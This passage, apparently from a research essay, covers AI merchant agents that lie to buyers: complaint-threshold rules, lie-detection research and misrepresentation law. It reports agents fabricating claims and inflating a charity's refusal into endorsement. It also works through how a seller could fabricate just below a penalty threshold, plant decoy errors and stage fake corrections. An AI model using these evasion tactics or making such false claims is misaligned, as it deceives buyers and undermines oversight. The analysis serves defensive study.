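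The note could also mislead an honest merchant. If a run of baseless complaints pushed the merchant above the deadband just after it truthfully added "ships in two days", the note would tell it to remove a true claim. A platform can penalise an outside merchant but usually can't edit its prompt, so the merchant's owner would have to install the note. The owner might want to, since fabrication reduces sales once the penalty applies.

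### How much a careful liar can hide

How much room the deadband gives a liar is easy to calculate. Suppose a misled buyer complains with probability p_det and a satisfied one with probability p_false. If a merchant fabricates a share f of its claims and every fabrication misleads the buyer who relies on it, its expected complaint rate is

D = p_false + (p_det − p_false)f.

The merchant escapes the penalty as long as D is no higher than τ. Setting D equal to p_false(1 + m) gives the largest share it can safely fabricate:

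f* = m · p_false/(p_det − p_false).

With a 50% margin and a baseless complaint rate of 5%, f* is 4.5% if 60% of misled buyers complain and 10% if only 30% do. If 60% complain but the baseless complaint rate rises to 20%, the platform has to raise τ to 30%, and f* becomes 25%. When p_det is no higher than τ, the merchant can fabricate everything.

The severity factor doesn't reduce f*, because below the deadband it multiplies zero. If buyers complain less about merchants they trust, as Yang and colleagues assume, a well-rated merchant can fabricate more than a badly rated one before the rule penalizes it.

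The paper also reports how much harm such a liar would do. A merchant that knew the rule perfectly would mislead 2.3% of buyers in the base case, 8.8% if the chance that a misled buyer complains fell to 30%, and 12.5% if baseless complaints quadrupled to 20%. These are shares of buyers who relied on a fabricated claim, whereas f* is a share of the merchant's claims.

Actual models were much worse at exploiting the deadband. Yang and colleagues told merchants that the platform ignored a small rate of complaints, without saying how small, and advised them to stay just below it. The models fabricated far too often, at rates of 47% to 77%, and their reputations collapsed. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the deadband is not much of a loophole. But under their rule these merchants still misled 24% to 35% of buyers, more than ten times as many as the perfect liar would have. Beta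 reputation and the moving average did about as well against them, while the cumulative sum let them mislead 52% to 71%. A model that was better at arithmetic, or a merchant that calculated the limit in ordinary software, would probably come closer to f*.

### Honest merchants that make mistakes

The honest merchant in these simulations never says anything false, so all the complaints it receives are baseless. But an honest merchant that uses a language model will sometimes describe a product incorrectly, and its customers will have good reason to complain.

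Models hallucinate even when they work from supplied documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) asked three tools questions about a set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM and 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and answers with one hallucination usually had several. These are rates per answer, not per claim, and the sample is small. Human sellers err too. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model's property descriptions mostly matched the facts supplied, while human estate agents' descriptions matched them less closely, though some of the mismatches may have been vague wording.

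Suppose, then, that an honest merchant errs in a share e of its claims, and that buyers complain about errors as often as they complain about lies. Its expected complaint rate is p_false + (p_det − p_false)e, and the platform can spare it only if

τ ≥ p_false + (p_det − p_false)e.

A liar whose model never errs can use all of this allowance for lies. If τ is set at the minimum, it can fabricate exactly a share e of its claims before any penalty applies. In the original calculation, the liar had less room to lie if more misled buyers complained. That is no longer true, because buyers who are more likely to report lies are also more likely to report errors, so τ has to rise to match.

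The margin makes matters worse. A platform that estimates its deadband from the complaints that honest merchants actually receive will be including complaints about their errors. If it then adds a margin m to the total, the liar's room becomes

f* + (1 + m)e.

The next table uses the same illustrative values as before, with p_false at 5%, p_det at 60% and m at 50%.

| Honest error rate | Lowest deadband that spares honest merchants | Liar's room at that deadband | Deadband with margin | Liar's room with margin |
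|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 1% | 8.3% | 6% |
| 7% | 8.9% | 7% | 13.3% | 15% |
| 24% | 18.2% | 24% | 27.3% | 41% |

If the platform kept the 7.5% deadband from the first row, it would penalise honest merchants with a 7% error rate, and the severity factor would make the penalty largest for the best-rated ones. Amazon's fixed limit would be even stricter. If 0.5% of satisfied customers and 30% of misled ones complained, a seller making one claim per order could get at most 1.7% of its claims wrong without exceeding that limit.

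Merchants may also be able to lie more than the table shows, because they can choose claims that buyers are unlikely to check. Managers in the Announcement Game similarly chose lies that no card could expose. Suppose buyers complain about only 30% of a merchant's lies but 60% of its honest errors. At the 8.9% deadband, the merchant could fabricate about 15% of its claims instead of 7%.

One defence of the deadband is that a liar that stays within the smallest allowance misleads no more buyers than an honest merchant with the error rate the platform tolerates. This assumes that buyers complain about lies and errors equally often. A platform that cares only about accuracy might accept this defence, but the liar can still save its false claims for the most profitable listings.

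### Putting money behind a claim

A merchant could instead deposit money that it forfeits if a particular claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with buyers and sellers that all ran on GPT-4o. Sellers earned $4 from honestly selling a good product and $6 from passing off a poor one as good. They could stake $8 on a claim that a product was good, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim. If the claim was false, the buyer received the stake and the seller lost $2 on the sale.

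With ratings alone, markets averaged 45.8 counterfeit sales per run. When sellers could also offer stakes, the average was 14.0, and both sides earned more. But each kind had only five runs, and the result depended on the set-up. In other runs, where sellers could talk to one another and faced financial pressure, there were fewer than ten counterfeit sales even without stakes. When that pressure came from a price war, stakes made little difference (8.0 compared with 9.8).

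A stake costs an honest merchant less than a liar because the honest merchant forfeits it less often. With these payoffs, a seller that paid for good products but unknowingly sold a faulty one 7% of the time would still average $3.44 a sale if buyers challenged every fault. Deception earns less than an honest sale if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. The seller can also choose not to stake a claim it isn't sure of. But Lei and colleagues assume that somebody can establish the truth whenever a buyer challenges a claim, and a complaint-based rule is meant to work without that information.

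### Older models and simulated buyers

The four models in Yang and colleagues' markets were small or already dated when the preprint appeared, and current models may fabricate less often or in different ways. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had newer models bargain when only one side knew all the facts. They rarely told outright lies, but they often misled the other side or withheld useful information. On a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4, with 2 as neutral, a judging model gave Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 1.04 as a seller and GPT-5.5 1.13. A buyer misled by statements that were each true has less to complain about, so a complaint-based rule would probably catch less of this behaviour.

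*Toolflation* (2026) studied how sellers' agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools that other agents might choose. When given a neutral instruction to compete, every seller model inflated its claims. Among other things, the models advertised kinds of data that the tool returned for fewer than half of the items looked up. Buyers who happened to get that data would have no reason to complain.

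Yang and colleagues' buyers are also simpler than real ones, because they complain with fixed probabilities and never coordinate. Real people and their agents can manipulate a record of complaints. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. A rival could instead make an honest merchant look bad. If the merchant has 200 orders and ten baseless complaints in a round, a rival's agent would need to place only six more orders and complain about each to push the merchant's complaint rate over a deadband of 7.5%.

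## Tests of whether an AI system believed what it said

Complaints can't show whether a merchant's agent believed what it wrote. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, people readily excused accidents when a computer revealed intentions, but nobody can read an AI agent's intentions so directly. Even an agent's private notes may not show whether it believed what it wrote. Tekofsky had access to such notes when reviewing what agents in the AI Village told outsiders for *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. The Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals.

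### Three hundred emails

Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained falsehoods, but the models had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

Some of the emails promoted a tool that Claude Opus 4.1 had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and it turned down both Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. The claim grew as the agents repeated it, and later emails said that a senior director had tested the tool and that Heifer had adopted it and was deploying it globally.

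Tekofsky looked for cases in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts) and then lied. The project had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours, and Tekofsky had not noticed any such case. The review therefore doesn't call the agents' falsehoods lies, although many were self-serving and the agents should have known better. This standard is cautious because a model can mislead someone without writing down a plan to do so.

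Sonnet 4.5's first mistake is fairly easy to classify as an honest error, because its reasoning shows how it misread the refusal. Opus 4.1's case is harder to classify, because its memory contained both Sonnet 4.5's claim and its own note of the refusal, but no sign of a plan to mislead. Tekofsky calls this doublethink.

OpenAI's o3 often filled gaps with invented placeholders, such as an account name, and Tekofsky suspects that it forgot they were invented when its memory was compressed. If so, it made its later statements about them in good faith. But o3 also announced, without checking, that it had won a vote on its own leadership, when 9 of the 13 votes were against it.

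Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up usage figures for a puzzle game. Its chain of thought contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which shows the purpose of the figures but not whether the model thought they were true. "Reckless" probably describes this better than "lie" or "hallucination".

### Asking the same question without pressure

One way to infer what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 test cases on this principle. Each includes a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, for example by making it a company's spokesman. They also ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief on the matter, so its answer under pressure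 can't count as a lie. Otherwise, they count a lie whenever the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answer.

By this test, a seller's agent that says 40 both when asked neutrally and when a sale depends on the answer is honest, even if the true number is 12. If it says 12 when asked neutrally but 40 when a sale depends on it, it has lied.

Published lie rates ranged from 26.6% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about facts but tended to lie more often. These models date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later test in which Llama-3.3-70B answered honestly in 53.6% of cases, rising to 81.2% when the experimenters adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty.

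The automated labels are imperfect. Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the labels in 86.4% of them. They also invited GPT-4o to drop its role and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of cases.

A bigger doubt is whether the models take the scenarios seriously. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the President. The model answered like a novelist, describing its own posture and expression between lines of dialogue. MASK would label the answer dishonest, though a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models react to being tested, chose MASK prompts because they give a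 model a plausible reason to comment on being tested.

A message that puts pressure on an AI system can also give it new information. Suppose a buyer says, "Your rival tells us you have only 12 left", and the seller's agent changes its answer from 40 to 12. The agent may have admitted a lie, given in to the buyer, or learned something new. *BeliefScope* (2026) criticises earlier tests of how models respond to users for not separating the effects of new evidence and pressure when both are present.

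### Repeating the question

If an agent is making up an answer, it may make up a different one next time. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* turns this into a measurement. The method puts the same question to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

−Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers agree, the result is 0, and if all ten differ, it is 2.3. An agent that says 40 five times, 12 three times and 25 twice scores 1.03. A high score suggests that the model has no stable belief about the answer.

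The paper applies the method only to confabulations, which it defines as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. It excludes lies and errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. Inconsistent answers are therefore evidence against a planned lie, but consistent answers don't establish one, because honest errors can also be consistent.

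The buyer has to ask in separate conversations, because an agent that can see its earlier answer will probably repeat it. A seller that stores its answers, as most sensible systems would, unintentionally defeats the test. It would repeat one arbitrary guess consistently, much as o3's memory may have led it to treat placeholders as facts. A liar could also vary its false figures on purpose to make them look like a malfunction.

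The test takes some computing, since ten answers make 45 pairs to compare. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average. For stock figures, comparing the answers takes almost no computing.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to distinguish lies from honest statements.

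In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access to a model's activations improves lie detection. They used replies by four open-weight models from Liars' Bench, a collection of statements labelled as honest or as lies. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors without access to activations averaged 0.90 when trained on 3,000 labelled replies. Detectors given activations from one layer reached 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000.

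The probes were trained on cases in which a prompt told the model to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lie, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind the probes on two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had picked up features of the original set-up rather than of lying.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested lies that came from training instead of a prompt. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, acted on a belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was real, the researchers gave these models unrelated tasks that depended on it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb can show the speaker's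 gender. The more consistent of the two base models acted on its assigned belief in 78% of such tasks.

On lies ordered by a prompt, three detectors that used activations or word probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. On the trained-in lies, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. If a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 wrongly flags 10% of honest statements, it catches 40% of lies, so it is four times as likely to flag a lie as an honest statement (a likelihood ratio of 4). At 0.50, the ratio is 1, so a flag is no evidence of a lie.

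A language model that read the chain of thought did better, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose chain of thought revealed the belief. They also recalculated a well-known earlier result, in which a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest statements. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the probe caught 73.2%. Better detectors may come. EleutherAI describes a month-long contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams tried to build them.

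### Asking the model whether it lied

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which models were asked directly whether they had lied. A large model, Qwen3-235B, identified its own lies almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 to 0.99 on the scale Goyal and colleagues used, while small models did little better than guessing. Models were better at judging a transcript presented as somebody else's than at answering "Did you lie?" in the original conversation, where they sometimes defended the lie.

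Hopkins and colleagues then trained a mid-sized model to answer the question correctly. Its score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. One explanation they offer is that a model may have no access to the causes of its own answers and so be unable to report them, however honest it is.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions and where it was unsure. A separate system scores the confession only for honesty. The model is rewarded for that score, and nothing it admits lowers the reward for its main answer.

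In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misconduct it failed to confess therefore depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 11% if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases and 44% if it misbehaved in 10%.

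OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. A false stock claim without a confession would therefore look more like an honest error than a lie. But a confession is about whether the model followed its instructions, so an agent whose principal told it to exaggerate stock might truthfully report that it had complied.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from prompts that encourage honesty and from training on general examples that discourage deception. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest persona in a separate set of weights, which stays switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona to be candid can't change how the model normally behaves.

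### What the buyer's agent could use

Most of this evidence is out of a counterpart's reach in a negotiation.

| Evidence | What it requires | Can the buyer's agent get it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without pressure | A setting where the seller's agent has no reason to lie | Rarely, since the seller's instructions apply to every customer |
| Repeated answers | Several separate conversations | Yes, unless the seller stores its answers |
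| Wording of the reply | Labelled lies by the same model | Sometimes, but poor on new kinds of lie |
| Activations | The model's weights and the full prompt | No |
| Chain of thought | The seller's logs | No |
| Confession | A model trained to confess, and the right to ask | No |

If the seller uses an open-weight model, the buyer can run the conversation through its own copy and read the activations. But the buyer won't have the seller's private instructions, and the activations may differ without them. For a closed model, the buyer needs the developer's help.

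Even official investigators may get little access to an AI system. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

A seller could volunteer its logs or its model's confessions to an independent auditor, but dishonest sellers have good reason not to. They could also choose a model that was not trained to confess. If honest sellers routinely shared these records, a refusal would be some evidence of dishonesty.

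### Which way the errors lean

The buyer can also look at who gained from a seller's false claims. An agent that misreads stock files at random should understate the stock about as often as it overstates it, and understatements lose it orders. Suppose 18 of a seller's 20 false claims favoured the seller. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of 18 or more would be

(190 + 20 + 1)/2²⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

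or about one in 5,000. The numbers in brackets are the ways in which exactly 18, 19 and 20 of the errors could favour the seller. The two unfavourable errors also give a rough estimate of how many favourable ones were honest. If errors were symmetrical, there would be about two, leaving 16 to explain.

But training can bias errors unintentionally. A developer that rewards a model for completed sales or satisfied customers may also be rewarding optimistic mistakes. The falsehoods in the AI Village mostly made the agents' work look better, yet Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) describes how this kind of dishonesty emerges in models trained on flawed examples or biased interactions with users. If three quarters of an honest agent's errors favour the seller, the chance that at least 18 of 20 errors will do so rises to 9%. The two unfavourable errors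 then imply about six honest favourable ones, which leaves 12 of the 18 to explain instead of 16.

The buyer could estimate this bias by testing the same model on similar stock files when no sale is at stake, but the test would miss any bias that appears only when the model is trying to sell something. Bias can also differ between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Tekofsky judged the most honest agent in the Village, also overstated its successes at times. More often it became discouraged, and it gave up on a game it was playing very well.

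The buyer's records may also be biased. An overstatement of stock leads to a short delivery, which the buyer notices, while an understatement sends the buyer elsewhere and may never be discovered. If the buyer discovers 90% of overstatements and 10% of understatements, then 90% of the recorded false claims, or 18 out of 20, will favour the seller even if an honest agent overstates and understates equally often. The test therefore needs a random sample of claims checked against the stock file, including claims that didn't lead to an order.

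Hopkins and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they measured flattery. Adding a user's opinion to a question sometimes changed a model's answer at random, towards the opinion or away from it. They first labelled every change towards the opinion as flattery. But if 15 answers move towards the opinion and 10 move away, chance could explain all but about five of the changes.

A liar who knows about the test can add harmless errors as decoys. With a 5% limit on false accusations, the buyer can suspect a seller only if at least 15 of its 20 errors are favourable, so a seller that tells 14 lies needs only six decoys to avoid suspicion. For example, it could understate its stock to customers who want only two units, at almost no cost. Weighing errors by value helps against this. If each lie gains $200 and each decoy costs $5, the seller has made $2,770 from its false claims, whereas unbiased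 errors should roughly cancel out over time. Decoys also count towards the limit under a review rule, so each one leaves the seller room for one fewer lie.

### When a correction is good evidence

Suppose the seller's agent writes an hour later, before the buyer has ordered, "I misread the file. We have 12 units, not 40." The correction will probably lose the seller the order. A liar who wanted the order would have kept quiet, so the correction is good evidence that the false claim was a mistake.

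Prompt corrections also make the rest of the record more informative. Suppose an honest agent errs in 7% of its claims and corrects 60% of these errors before anyone relies on them. A dishonest agent lies in 20% of its claims and errs in 7% of the others, and it corrects 60% of its errors in the same way but none of its lies. The dishonest agent has 3.7 times as many false claims as the honest one if the buyer counts them all, and 7.9 times as many if the buyer leaves out the corrected ones.

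If a buyer punished corrected claims as heavily as uncorrected ones, agents would stop correcting themselves and the buyer would lose this benefit. OpenAI protects confessions from punishment for a similar reason. In trade, though, the protection can't be complete, because an agent that admits to having only 12 units may lose the sale whatever the buyer's rule is.

Once a lie has had its intended effect, a liar can imitate an honest correction and lose little by it. If the buyer has already turned down another supplier, the seller's agent can "discover" the mistake just before delivery and still sell its 12 units. It can also wait to see whether the buyer is going to check the claim, and withdraw it only if so. And it can make trivial errors on purpose, then correct them to seem scrupulous. The buyer should give credit only for corrections that arrive before it has relied on the claim or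 announced a check, and more credit when the seller stands to lose more by making the correction.

The absence of a correction is weaker evidence, because an agent rarely knows that it has hallucinated. Before a large order, the buyer's agent can ask the seller's agent to reread the file and quote the relevant line. If the file says 12 and the seller's agent had said 40 by honest mistake, it would probably find the 12 on rereading. If it repeats 40, it may be misreading the file consistently, but a one-time mistake is no longer a convincing explanation.

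### Does the word "lie" assume the answer?

The lie detectors were trained, or at least tested, on examples that someone had labelled as lies. Smith and colleagues object that whoever labels an example as a lie has already assumed what the model believed, which is what the detector is supposed to determine.

A model that says something false may sometimes be following a reflex rather than trying to deceive. A stick insect deceives birds without any plan, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A seller's agent could have learned to say "plenty in stock" because that phrase tends to precede a sale. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes. If the buyer mentions that it can see the warehouse count, an agent trying to deceive has a reason to stop exaggerating, while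 one acting on reflex may carry on.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to talk Gemini out of that belief. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. An answer that contradicts a model's usual view may therefore be sincere. If a seller's instructions give a false stock figure, an agent that repeats it may be as honest as one that reports a figure from an outdated file.

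One reply is to set aside intent and look only for statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues agree that such statements are easier to produce for study, but identifying them still requires knowing what the model believes. Another reply is to rely on the chain of thought. Smith and colleagues regard an explicit plan to deceive as generally clear evidence, but warn that future models may be able to deceive without writing one down.

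Cooney and colleagues trained a belief into a model and verified it by checking that it affected unrelated tasks. They acknowledge that this is circular, because a researcher can verify a hidden belief only if it shows up somewhere. The test therefore excludes lies that leave no trace, so a detector may look better than it is. They also distinguish between using a detector to make confident claims about a model's beliefs, which they consider far out of reach, and using it as one sign of misconduct among several. The second use may be enough for a buyer deciding how far to trust a seller, which requires only a likelihood ratio, but not for calling a particular statement a lie.

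Actions may be better evidence than anything an agent says about itself. Smith and colleagues note that the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what the speaker claims to believe. If the seller's agent tells the buyer that 40 units are in stock and, a minute later, sends the factory an urgent order for the missing 28, it evidently knew there were only 12. The buyer would need the seller's records to discover this. Courts also infer intent from conduct, and they can order a seller to hand over its records.

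## The law of misrepresentation applied to AI errors

Judges had to work out what speakers believed long before there were language models. In 1883, the directors of a tramway company in Plymouth issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. That right depended on the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it for all but certain parts of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued five directors for deceit. He won in the Court of Appeal but lost in the House of Lords. That decision, *Derry v Peek* (1889), remains the foundation of the English law of deceit, according to a March 2026 update to LawTeacher's summary of the case.

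### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent statements

Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He thought recklessness was one way of not believing a statement, since someone who doesn't care whether a thing is true has no real belief about it. The speaker's motive is irrelevant, so a reckless false statement is fraudulent even if the speaker meant no harm.

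A false statement is not fraud if the speaker honestly believes it, however poor the grounds. One director, a barrister, had assumed that the Board would consent because it had seen the company's plans and raised no objection. The Court of Appeal had held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. The Lords rejected that test, though Herschell added that a lack of reasonable grounds may suggest the speaker never held the belief. He also considered a speaker who deliberately avoids finding out the truth as fraudulent as one who knows it. Maitland Chambers' *FoodCo UK LLP (T/A Muffin Break) & Ors v Henry Boot Developments* (2010) shows that judges still treat weak grounds as evidence of fraud but not as fraud itself.

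Herschell reached this result somewhat reluctantly. He saw a good case for making careless statements in a prospectus unlawful, but thought the change should be left to Parliament. Parliament made it for prospectuses in 1890, and for contracts generally in the Misrepresentation Act 1967. English law now has three grades of false statement, and other common-law countries make similar distinctions.

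| Grade | What the seller believed | What the buyer can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | That the statement was false, or nothing definite | Cancellation of the deal, and damages for all direct losses |
| Negligent | That it was true, without reasonable grounds | Cancellation and damages |
| Innocent | That it was true, on reasonable grounds | Cancellation, or damages instead if the court prefers |

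Lawyers call the cancellation rescission. Each side gives back what it received, so rescission is usually unavailable once the buyer has resold the goods. Under the 1967 Act, the buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller was careless, because the seller has to prove that it had reasonable grounds for its statement.

Suppose the seller's agent reports a rival offer that doesn't exist, and the buyer's agent overpays by $5 a unit for 40 units. If the seller was fraudulent or negligent, the buyer can recover the $200. If the seller was innocent, the buyer can return the goods, but if it has already resold them it may get nothing. For a false stock figure, the buyer often has a simpler claim, because a seller that promised 30 units and delivered 12 has broken its contract, whatever it believed about its stock.

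A speaker who discovers a mistake before the deal is made has to correct it. In With v O'Flanagan, an English case of 1936, a doctor selling his practice had truthfully said that it earned about £2,000 a year. He then fell ill and lost most of his patients, but didn't tell the buyers before they signed. The Court of Appeal let them cancel. Silence after discovering an error can amount to fraud, because the speaker no longer believes what the buyer is relying on. If the seller's agent finds at noon that the figure in the file is 12, its principal can't defend an order placed at one o'clock by pointing out that everyone believed it was 40 that morning.

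A hallucination is harder to grade. If an agent writes "40 units" after its query returns no data, probably nobody at the seller's firm had any belief about the number. A seller that knew its agent did this and left it running would closely resemble Herschell's speaker who avoids finding out the truth. A seller that had tested the agent and had no reason to expect the problem would probably be negligent at worst.

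### What the grading saves honest sellers

Suppose the invented rival offer earns the seller $200 and costs the buyer $200, and buyers discover half of such falsehoods. A rule that ignored fault would have to charge sellers at least $400 for each discovered falsehood to keep lying from being profitable. Honest sellers would also have to pay at least $400 for each discovered mistake.

Now suppose that every seller pays $200 in compensation, and that a seller found to have committed fraud pays a further penalty. Proving fraud is hard, so say that courts recognise only a quarter of the discovered lies. A penalty of $800 is then just enough, since

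0.5 × (200 + 0.25 × 800) = 200.

An honest seller pays an average of $208 per discovered error if courts mistake one honest error in 100 for fraud, and $280 if they mistake one in ten. Both amounts are much less than $400, so even poor evidence of intent can save honest sellers a lot of money.

The saving depends on fraud carrying an extra penalty. English courts rarely award punitive damages for deceit, so most of that penalty has to come from wider liability, legal costs and lost reputation.

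### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked two flights between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused the refund, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

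In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

To show negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. None of this requires an intention to deceive, so the tribunal didn't need to ask what the chatbot meant or believed. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline argued that the correct information was on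 the page the chatbot linked to, but it couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars, and the tribunal calculated that the reduced fares would have cost $979.48. It awarded the difference of $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02.

Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the *Moffatt* decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. It is also a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence of how often the chatbot erred or how the airline had tested it. A company whose well-tested chatbot made one mistake in 10,000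 answers might lose on the same reasoning, although it could offer some evidence of care.

The award made Air Canada roughly honour what its chatbot had said, with no added penalty. This compensates the customer but is a poor deterrent. If only one misled customer in ten pursued a claim, an airline would keep the extra fares from the other nine.

### Invented citations in court filings

Courts have far more experience with hallucinations in court filings, where lawyers keep citing cases invented by language models. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions about them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according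 to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-technology vendor. These counts can't provide an error rate, because the database relies on people sending in cases and nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed.

Judges mostly ask whether the lawyer checked, which is easier to establish than what a model believed. Lawyers need to check whichever tool they use. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

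A lawyer who fails to check but admits it may receive a fairly light penalty. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case from May 2026 in which a judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations. The lawyer admitted that he had used Claude. After a law clerk caught other invented quotations in a first draft, he had asked Claude to fix them. He then filed the result without reading it, believing it was accurate. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

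A lack of candour can increase the penalty for AI errors. In a New York case from April 2026, quoted in Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the court ordered a lawyer to explain how invented cases had got into two of her briefs. She described her "typical" process, which included checking every citation by hand, but never said where the citations came from. The judge concluded that she could not have made such checks and fined her $2,500.

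Lawyers run the greatest risk when they repeat the error after a court has questioned it. In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases that a lawyer cited in one brief did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, he filed a document that contained another false citation and, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation*, blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms rather than intentional misconduct". He then filed a third document with one more. The court had to find bad faith to punish him on its own initiative. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that it found he had known, or consciously avoided learning, that his citations were unsound. This closely resembles Herschell's test for a speaker who avoids finding out the truth. In February 2026 the court entered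 judgment against the lawyer's client without a trial, and in October it ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a similar escalation in another New York case. In August 2025, the judge treated signs of AI drafting only as evidence that the lawyer had neglected his duties. By June 2026, after many more such filings in breach of a court order, the plaintiff's side had to pay the defendants' fees, partly because of invented cases.

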